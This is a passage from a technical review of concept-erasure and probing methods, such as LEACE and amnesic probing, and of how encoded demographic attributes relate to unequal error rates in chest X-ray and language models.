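| LEACE | (2, 2) | s | s |

Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear predictor of the attribute can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average features. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing each person's prediction with their group's average prediction never raises the average loss. If the groups have the same average features, they also have the same average prediction, so the replacement is a constant guess. Of all the linear edits that make the groups' average features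 equal, with or without an added constant, LEACE changes the features least in mean squared distance.

*MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing the difference in averages gives the same result as LEACE when the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. In the example the features are correlated, so the two edits differ.

The guarantee covers only the patients used to compute m, Σ and c. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained and tested on those patients must score exactly 0.5, so this score is no evidence about new patients. The guarantee also does not cover non-linear probes. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear probe without damaging the features requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

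### Amnesic probing and its random control

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses erasure to test whether a language model uses a property. They removed the property from the model's internal features, ran the remaining layers with their original weights, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Because almost any edit harms a network somewhat, they compared this damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

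When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT, the result depended on the erasure method. Removing part-of-speech information by repeated projection did the most damage at layer 6. Removing it with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes identify parts of speech best in earlier layers, so a property does not necessarily matter most in the layer where it is easiest to read.

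They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser that ignores correlations between features. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. Someone who had only the older eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

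The random control matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. Eighteen random directions out of BERT's 768 contain about 2.3% of the features' variance on average, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may contain much more. A stricter control would change the features along random directions by as much as the erasure does.

### Keeping the head or retraining it

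After erasing the attribute, auditors can run the original main head on the edited features to test whether it relied on what they removed, or train a new head to test whether the task can be done without it. In the table, removing the difference in averages leaves the original head with a score of 0 for everyone, but a new head can use h₂ to detect fluid from s alone.

Keeping the original head comes closer to testing whether the model uses the attribute, but it can falsely indicate reliance if the edit produces features unlike any the head was trained on. Retraining avoids this problem, but it can hide the original head's reliance on the attribute because the new head learns to use a substitute. Retraining also makes the choice of eraser less important. LEACE and the simpler removal of averages both leave a new linear head with s. After retraining the linear heads, He and colleagues found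 a difference of at most 0.009 in AUROC between LEACE and another eraser that removes the same direction.

Belrose and colleagues appear to have tried both designs on BERT features of short biographies, with profession as the main task and gender as the attribute. They describe the first classifier ambiguously, but they contrast it with a "re-fitted" one, which suggests it was the original. The gap is the typical difference in true positive rate between women and men across professions.

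| Features and classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| Gender erased, classifier apparently kept | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier retrained | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Retraining recovered part of the lost accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. So a developer who erases an attribute and then gives the features to someone else should expect less benefit than a test with the original head suggests.

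### Twenty-four attributes in six X-ray models

Kim and colleagues used the retrained design on 230,697 films of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. They tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. With ten X-ray findings and six frozen foundation models, this gave 1,440 combinations. For each one, they removed the attribute by the linear subtraction described earlier and recorded the drop in AUROC.

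They compared the drops with the odds ratio between the attribute and the finding, which is the odds of the finding in patients with the attribute divided by the odds in patients without it. An odds ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, means no association.

| Attribute | Encoding (AUROC) | Average size of log odds ratio | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 0.018 |
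| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.347 | 0.015 |
| Age | (R² = 0.555) | 0.226 | 0.012 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.830 | 0.237 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | below 0.001 |

The size of the log odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variance in the drops. Among the attributes with two values, encoding strength explained only another 0.6%. The order of the attributes was almost the same in all six models, although their designs and training data differed widely.

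Retraining the heads helps explain this pattern. When an attribute is removed, a new head loses only the information about the finding that the other features cannot replace. The average for sex corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.1, so there was little to lose, however much a head trained on the original features relied on sex. The result shows that these findings can be detected without the linear trace of sex, but not that the original heads did not use it.

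Odds ratios are also an imperfect guide to how much performance drops when an attribute is removed. Age and race had almost the same average association with the findings, but removing age reduced performance eight times as much. Kim and colleagues explain that the association with race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from other illnesses. When they fitted the relationship between odds ratios and performance loss on nine findings and used it to predict the loss for the tenth, the prediction beat a constant guess for only six of the ten.

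A small non-linear network could still predict sex from the edited features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, both higher than the linear probes' scores before removal. Part of this performance may come from the removal method, which subtracts an amount that depends on each patient's recorded attribute. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.6 in women and 0.4 in men. Subtracting each group's average leaves women with 0.4 or −0.6 and men with 0.6 or −0.4. The averages are now equal, but the value identifies every patient's sex. LEACE computes its edit from the features alone, so it cannot add information in this way.

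Kim and colleagues also erased five of the attributes non-linearly, with random directions as a control. The order of the effects stayed the same, with sex and race at the bottom, but their effects were about a fifth of the effect for heart failure. With linear erasure, the effect for race was a twelfth of the effect for heart failure. The model may therefore make some non-linear use of sex and race.

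Removing race barely changed the average AUROC gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead widened the gap to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the widening to the loss of useful heart-related information, which harmed predictions for some groups more than others.

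### Erasure and missed disease in younger patients

Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to the features that two foundation models extracted from CheXpert X-rays, erasing sex, race and age together. They then repeated their whole audit on the edited features, apparently training new heads to do so. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients whom the model classifies as healthy, and compared each group's rate with that of the largest group. The table gives the differences for heads with one hidden layer, averaged over three seeds.

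| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The fall for patients under 40 was consistent across seeds in both models. The change for Black patients was not statistically significant in BiomedCLIP and was small in RAD-DINO. Erasure lowered the AUROC for disease by about 0.02 in BiomedCLIP and 0.01 in RAD-DINO.

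A learned age term like the one in the effusion example could produce this pattern, because it would lower younger patients' disease scores until erasure removed it. But the audit sets its decision thresholds on validation patients, so repeating the audit after erasure may have moved the thresholds, and a new threshold can change a gap by itself. Reporting each group's rate before and after erasure, as well as the gap, would help separate the two effects. Erasing a random direction as a control would show how much any edit of this size changes the gaps.

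Erasure did not make patients' records more private. Askari and Golnari simulated an attacker who tries to tell whether a patient was in the training set. After erasure, the attack's AUROC went from 0.698 to 0.700 for BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 for RAD-DINO. Training the RAD-DINO head for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 had a much larger effect. It lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694, and the head detected disease equally well.

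The privacy result applies only to attribute information that a linear probe can recover. After erasure, a non-linear probe still predicted sex from the RAD-DINO features with an AUROC of 0.994, so the experiment cannot show how complete erasure would affect privacy.

### When the attribute and the disease go together

Kumar and colleagues raised the main objection to these methods in 2022. According to Belrose and colleagues' summary, that work showed in theory and in experiments that repeated projection needlessly damages useful parts of the representation. The problem is worst when the attribute and the disease are correlated. A probe for age can then improve its score by relying on signs of effusion. Removing the probe's direction removes some of those signs, which makes the disease output worse even if the head never used age. The random-direction control does not catch this, because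 random directions have no particular connection with effusion.

One reply is to use an eraser that changes as little as possible, such as LEACE. But He and colleagues proved that a better eraser cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a linear disease score averages m₁ in healthy older patients and m₀ in healthy younger ones, and is d higher in sick patients of either group. If shares π₁ and π₀ of the two groups are sick, the group averages are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Linear erasure makes these averages equal, so

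m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have an effusion, and sick patients score d higher than healthy ones in both groups, the groups can have equal average scores only if older patients score 0.4d lower than younger patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, the gap between sick and healthy patients must differ between the groups. Equalizing the averages therefore leads to missed effusions in the group where effusions are common. Something like this may have happened to the patients over 80 in Askari and Golnari's study. Before erasure, the model using BiomedCLIP had a rate of missed disease 0.027 lower for these patients than for the largest group. After erasure, the rate was 0.035 higher than for the largest group. The proof does not strictly apply to this study, because it used non-linear heads.

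He and colleagues tested how removing the attribute affected performance on the main task, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task was detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the films with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. They also tested a variant called TC-LEACE, which equalises the average features of films with and without a tube, separately for patients who have a pneumothorax and those who don't. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO features.

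| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, new linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, new non-linear head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among films with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear head's performance by 0.176. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss without making the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Much of the loss came from removing the link between tubes and the disease itself, but an auditor who saw only the LEACE result might have concluded that the pneumothorax head relied heavily on tubes.

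TC-LEACE is therefore the better choice for testing whether an output depends on an attribute beyond that attribute's link with the disease. But it needs enough patients with every combination of attribute and disease, and here only about 100 training films showed a tube without a pneumothorax. It also offers little when the association is weak. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, LEACE reduced performance only slightly for most pairs, and TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE on the most weakly associated ones. Sex and race are usually much less closely tied to a chest finding than a tube is to a pneumothorax, so the conflict matters more for age and treatments.

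### Editing race and gender in language models

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change a name in a text and keep everything else the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates, using pairs of résumés that differed only in details that signalled race or gender. When a simple prompt warned against bias, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points. Adding details about a real company raised the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates.

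They then edited the models' internal features without changing any weights. For race, they took the difference between the average features for White and Black people in a separate set of artificial texts, rescaled it and used it as the direction u. They did the same for gender. At every word and every layer, they moved the features v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

v′ = v − (u·v − b)u.

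The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership in a college's alumni group. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias, so the models had not begun to accept or reject everyone. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Setting the projection to zero instead of the midpoint left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so an unsuitable edit can be mistaken for evidence that a model uses the attribute.

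This is stronger evidence of use than the X-ray studies provide, because the model made every decision with its original weights and each pair of résumés had the same qualifications. But Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, so we can't tell how much each direction contributed. Such edits may also fail on other prompts. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models by erasing a set of directions, but that the edit worked poorly when the prompts were worded differently.

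A second attribute can serve as a control. In the clearest case in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a gender direction from a Mistral model lowered the measure of gender-linked recommendations by 0.169 and changed the measure for race by only 0.004. General damage to the model would probably have changed both measures.

A single direction does not always account for the whole effect. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes a model that had to label people in images as male or female. After the researchers removed one gender direction at one layer, the model still answered "female" for 30% of the images of nurses. The researchers had expected a partial effect because gender information is spread over many directions and layers.

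#### Adding the attribute instead of removing it

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested mortgage decisions by the language model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with names associated with White people and 27.13% of those with names associated with Black people. They then took the average difference between the model's features for the two groups, multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the features of approved White applicants. In the middle layers, the largest multiple turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Pushing the features of rejected Black applicants towards the White average rarely produced an approval.

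They conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that could still affect decisions. The experiment shows that later layers respond to this direction when it is strong enough. But the average difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical representation, so multiplying it by 40 makes a very large change. At its normal size, the difference had no measurable effect on approvals.

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names associated with the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller change. Scaling the placebo and race differences to the same length would show whether the direction matters or only the size.

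Adding a direction can also change the output without removing the original attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits meant to switch gender in the features of Llama-2-7B, with the output head kept fixed. Adding a direction made the head score words of the new gender higher in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained probe recovered the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. A non-linear method switched the head's output in 99.2% of cases and lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 63.3%, but it also lowered the accuracy of a probe for profession by 6.7 points.

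Information that is easy to read from a language model's features can also have little influence on its predictions. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of different demographic groups. The differences between groups in the model's internal features often resembled the real differences in opinion. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

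### Changing the image instead of the features

A counterfactual image, the equivalent of swapping a name, shows how the same patient's film would look if the attribute were different. Auditors pass the original and counterfactual images through the unchanged network and compare the disease scores. This tests every layer, whereas erasing the attribute from the last layer cannot detect whether earlier layers used it and passed on only the result.

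With artificial data, such as the coloured squares of Brown and colleagues or the synthetic brain scans, the second version can be exact. For a real chest X-ray, someone has to train another network to make the change, and that network can learn the same correlations as the disease model. If older patients in its training data have more effusions, making an X-ray look older may also add fluid, and a higher disease score would then be correct. Radiologists who do not know which version they are looking at should check that the signs of disease are the same in both before auditors treat a change in the score as evidence that the model uses the attribute.

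## What attribute encoding says about unequal errors between groups

Encoding matters in practice if it leads to more errors for some patients than for others. In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that X-ray models more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid. A year later, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise race, which made encoding an obvious candidate explanation for these gaps.

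### Encoding and error gaps across thousands of models

The largest study of this link is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). It trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four outputs ("no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve choices of settings such as the learning rate, and three seeds. It measured encoding with a linear probe on each model's frozen features.

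Each gap is the difference between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100, in the rate of the error that could leave a sick patient untreated. For "no finding", this is the false positive rate. For the three diseases, it is the false negative rate, the share of films with the disease that the model misses. Some age gaps reached 30 percentage points. The table shows how closely encoding correlated with the gaps across models.

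| Output | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

The researchers take this as a sign that models use the encoded attributes as shortcuts, although they also note that a model may encode an attribute without using it. The correlations can't show whether the models use the attributes, because nobody set the strength of the encoding. It varied with the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the seed, which affect everything a network learns. For example, a model that fits its training data more closely might acquire both clearer age features and a stronger reliance on the type of X-ray machine. If one such factor accounted for 80% of the variance in both the encoding and the gap, and the rest were unrelated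 noise, the two would correlate at √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8 even though neither affected the other.

Each correlation also rests on fewer models than the total, roughly 25 to 35 judging by its size and p-value. Some of those models probably differ only in their random seed.

Within a single model, the attribute encoded best can have the smallest error gap between groups. In the CheXpert audit by Askari and Golnari, linear probes on the foundation model RAD-DINO predicted sex with an AUROC of 1.00, age group with 0.90 and race with 0.78. Yet the gap in missed disease was close to zero between the sexes and exceeded 10 percentage points for patients under 40 and for Black patients. Kim and colleagues also found a racial gap in AUROC far larger than the loss from removing race. Shortcut testing deliberately changes the encoding, so it comes closer to testing whether a model uses the attribute. In those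 tests, models with similar encoding had very different gaps.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* included training methods meant to correct the gaps. One gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently predicts worst, and another uses gradient reversal. With ordinary training, the false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Both methods produced models that closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. This is better evidence than the correlations that the model uses the attribute, because the researchers deliberately weakened the link between the group and the prediction. But the methods also change other features, so they don't isolate the attribute.

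The corrections had a drawback in calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, 30% of the films scored at 0.3 show the disease. For "no finding", the models with smaller error gaps between age groups had larger differences in calibration between those groups (r = −0.85). A doctor would have to interpret the same score differently in a young and an old patient.

Fairness at one hospital also did not carry over reliably to others. The researchers tested the MIMIC-CXR models on five other collections combined. In 5 of 16 combinations of output and attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the other collections, and in three more the relationship was weakly positive. The researchers also tested a "no finding" model from CheXpert on MIMIC-CXR. The model had no significant gap between the sexes on CheXpert, but on MIMIC-CXR its false positive rate was higher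 by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The researchers then asked which model a developer who has data from only one hospital should choose. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, output and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at that hospital. Of the six training methods, gradient reversal did best.

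The study does not establish why, but there are two plausible reasons. The first is that a model can have equal error rates at the hospital where it was trained either because it ignores age or because it uses age in a way that happens to cancel some other difference. The breast-tissue correction described earlier works by cancelling, and it can fail at a hospital that positions patients differently. A model that ignores age has no such correction to fail, and choosing the weakest encoding favours such models. The second reason is chance. When many models are compared on noisy estimates of the gap in error rates, the smallest gap is partly due to luck, and that part won't carry over to another hospital.

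The p-values overstate the evidence for this advice. The comparison between the two ways of choosing a model has a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴, but a rank test on two sets of 42 values cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The test must have treated the 1,000 random resamples of those values as separate data, so drawing more resamples would have made the p-value even smaller.

### The same ranking with different error rates

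Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether gaps between groups come from how well a model ranks patients or from where the threshold falls. They took frozen features from nine public image networks and trained a linear head on each for each of 13 findings, for a total of 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to flag 80% of the validation films that had the finding. Within each hospital, they compared the highest and lowest values among the race groups. They also resampled the patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

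| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC difference | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant false positive difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median false positive difference | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Median false positive difference expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

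A smaller study of a single network, *meval* (2025), had found the same contrast between ranking and error rates on MIMIC-CXR.

The AUROC result does not prove that the models rank images equally well in all groups. On MIMIC-CXR, a difference in AUROC typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

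Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall. On MIMIC-CXR, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of the clear films of Hispanic patients and 28% of those of White patients, but detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Yang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off for "no finding".

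Suppose effusion scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's scores are all 0.44 lower than group A's. The threshold is 0.66.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, clear films | 0 | −0.44 |
| Average score, films with fluid | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.14 |

As in the earlier example with four scores, the shift leaves the ranking within each group unchanged but moves some of group B's films below the threshold.

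A model that used race could produce exactly this shift. With these distributions, each unit of score changes the log-odds by 1.5, so a shift of 0.44 units changes them by 0.66. Bayes' rule gives the same adjustment for the difference in effusion rates between White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. A model that recognised race and applied those rates would miss 14 more effusions per 100 in group B, but the AUROC within each group would not change.

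An audit that reports only AUROC would miss this effect. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) still compares groups by AUROC alone, on test sets resampled to equalise disease rates. Resampling doesn't help, because a constant shift in one group's scores leaves that group's AUROC unchanged at any disease rate.

However, a shift in scores does not prove that the model uses race. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the trained backbones with one that had random weights, the median false positive difference within hospitals was 0.093, almost the same as the 0.092 for the public networks. Training backbones on equal numbers of films from each race category gave 0.096. So the gap does not depend on what a backbone learned in training. The heads could still be using race, because Glocker and colleagues found that even random backbones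 pass on some information about it.

Separate thresholds for each group may be enough to correct gaps that come from a shift, and they require no retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold first but did not test a correction. Age gaps are harder to correct because the AUROC also differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and changing thresholds cannot improve a model's ranking.

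### Unequal errors without use of the attribute

A model can have unequal error rates between groups even if it gives every patient the correct risk. Suppose a model with a threshold of 0.5 scores ambiguous films at 0.3 and films with a distinct shadow at 0.8, and both scores are right in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous films | 50, of which 15 show disease | 80, of which 24 show disease |
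| Films with a distinct shadow | 50, of which 40 show disease | 20, of which 16 show disease |
| True positive rate | 40/55 = 0.73 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 10/45 = 0.22 | 4/60 = 0.07 |

The score depends only on the shadow, so identical films get identical scores. The error rates differ because group B has more ambiguous films. The score alone predicts group membership with an AUROC of 0.65, so an auditor would find both that the model encodes group membership and that its error rates differ between groups, even though the model does not use group membership.

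Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They compare several ways in which groups can differ and ask what the best possible model would do in each case. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and sick patients look the same in both, a model without access to group membership has the same true and false positive rates in both groups. Under the other differences they consider, even the best model usually has unequal rates. They therefore regard equal performance as an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real health disparities.

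Differences in prevalence can still cause another inequality, in which a flag is wrong more often in the group where the disease is rarer. With a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, 60% of flagged patients have the disease if its prevalence is 27%, but only 43% do if it is 16%.

Pooling patients from different hospitals can also create gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled their test patients, 40 of the 117 models had significant AUROC differences by race, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals contributed different proportions of each race group, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races.

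#### Errors in the labels

Wrong test labels can make a model look worse in one group than it is, as in the earlier example of mislabelled clear films. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* reports that earlier work found high rates of random label errors in standard chest X-ray datasets, with the highest rates in the oldest patients.

Systematic label errors in the training data can do more damage. If the labels miss disease more often in one group, recognising that group helps a network predict the labels, so it learns to give those patients lower scores. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a simulation of such errors with breast density in mammograms. Mislabelling one group changed the network's features, and the effect on each group's performance depended on whether the researchers set the threshold on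 correctly labelled patients. An auditor who validates on the same faulty labels could therefore choose a poor threshold without noticing.

It is unclear how much label errors contribute to the gaps between groups in chest X-rays. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed at similar rates across sex and race groups, and infers that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. But comparing radiologists with each other cannot reveal mistakes they share, or mistakes by the software that extracts labels from their reports.

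#### Image quality and the type of X-ray

Some patients are harder to image, for example because breast and fat tissue obscures part of the picture (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*). A good model should be less confident about these images, even when the disease is the same.

The view, meaning the direction of the X-ray beam, also matters. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each view. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, view and age band, the false positive difference by race was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* similarly reports that balancing the test set by age, race and disease rate shrank some gaps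 but left significant ones.

### When age or sex belongs in the prediction

Doctors consider age and sex because both change the probability of many diseases. Breast cancer is the clearest case, and a detector that flagged it equally often in men and women would be wrong about many people of one sex or the other. Sex can also change how an image should be read, as in the breast-tissue example, and organ size varies with both age and sex.

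*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. This is easier for sex and breast cancer than for race and chest disease, because race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and such links vary between places and over time. The study leaves it to those who deploy a model to decide whether to use race as a proxy for such causes.

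Petersen and colleagues suggest that implicit encoding may have an advantage over recorded categories, because a network could learn only the physical differences that matter for the diagnosis and represent them on a continuous scale. That might serve mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than a rule with fixed groups. They call this an idealised view, and it is an open question whether real networks achieve it.

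### The case for and against removing the attribute

The argument for removing group information is that a head cannot use information it does not receive. Gradient reversal's good average results at new hospitals support this argument. However, complete removal makes a shared threshold flag the same share of each group. If no probe of any kind can recover the group, the features must have the same distribution in every group, and so must the scores.

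This forces errors whenever the disease is more common in one group. Let q be the share of patients the model flags, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two groups with the disease. The error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's share, so

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₀| ≥ |π₁ − π₀|.

If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have an effusion, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.40 once age is removed from the representation. For White and Black patients in CheXpert, whose effusion rates are 41% and 33%, the minimum after removing race is only 0.08. In theory, removing race therefore forces much less error than removing age does in this example.

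A weaker requirement is that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the features have the same distribution across groups. This allows disease rates to differ and makes the error rates equal. Petersen and colleagues object that it can still erase real differences. If the disease tends to be more severe in one group, the backbone has to represent a severe case in that group like a milder case in the other. Patients with similar films may then get different scores because of their group, which removal was supposed to prevent. They conclude that removing the attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

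Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements on two chest X-ray tasks and five tabular datasets in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* The table shows one X-ray task, oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) in CheXpert with sex as the attribute, and one tabular dataset, the Dutch records. The researchers removed half of the women with oedema to make the disease rates differ more between the sexes, and made a similar cut in the tabular data. The error gap measures differences in true and false positive rates between the groups, and the calibration gap measures how differently the scores over- or underestimate risk in the two groups.

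| Data | Requirement | AUROC for the task | Best probe for the group | Error gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Oedema | Same features overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Oedema | Same features within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Dutch records | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch records | Same features overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
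| Dutch records | Same features within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

On the Dutch records, making the features the same overall across groups lowered accuracy and increased the error gap sixfold, as the theory predicts. On the X-rays, the same requirement halved the error gap with almost no loss of AUROC, although calibration got worse. Removal was less complete there, since a probe could still predict sex from the X-ray features with an AUROC of 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains the benefits in earlier studies. They recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair predictions, rather than trying to eliminate it.

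#### A proof about training and test data from the same source

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a more general limit on removing attribute information. They divide what an image shows into features caused by the disease, X_Z, and features caused by the attribute, X_A. They call data unbiased if X_A does not help predict the label Y once X_Z is known. Removal is effective if it takes out attribute information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if the remaining features predict the test labels as well as the full image does. Their theorem is that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution.

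The proof has three steps:

1. Assume that ordinary training encodes X_A only if it helps to predict Y. If there was attribute information to remove, X_A must have been useful in the training data.
2. After removal, the representation can depend only on X_Z. If nothing useful is missing at test time, X_A must be useless in the test data.
3. X_A cannot be both useful and useless in data with the same distribution.

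The assumption in step 1 is weak because real networks often keep information that does not help with their task. The disease model that Glocker and colleagues trained only on White patients encoded race as well as the other models did, and Ravichander and colleagues could recover verb tense from networks even though it was useless for their task. Removing such information could be both effective and harmless. Step 2 does not depend on that assumption, so if attribute features improve predictions for the patients a model will serve, removing them still makes those predictions worse.

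Jones and colleagues also did 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and eye images. When the training and test data came from the same source, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups, for every dataset and attribute. They then biased the training data against one group by altering the images, the disease rate or the labels, and tested on unaltered data. Removal helped that group when they had altered the images and the group was easy to recognise. It helped little when they had altered the disease rate or the labels. When groups were hard to recognise, removal made predictions worse for both, perhaps because the features for group and disease overlapped.

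The theorem is compatible with the success of gradient reversal in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Reversal made error rates more equal at the original hospital, but the theorem is about how well a model predicts, and error rates can become more equal while predictions get worse. The theorem does not apply at the new hospitals because their data had a different distribution. Removing the attribute can improve predictions at a new hospital if the attribute was linked to disease only at the first one, but it will make them worse if the link also holds at the new one.
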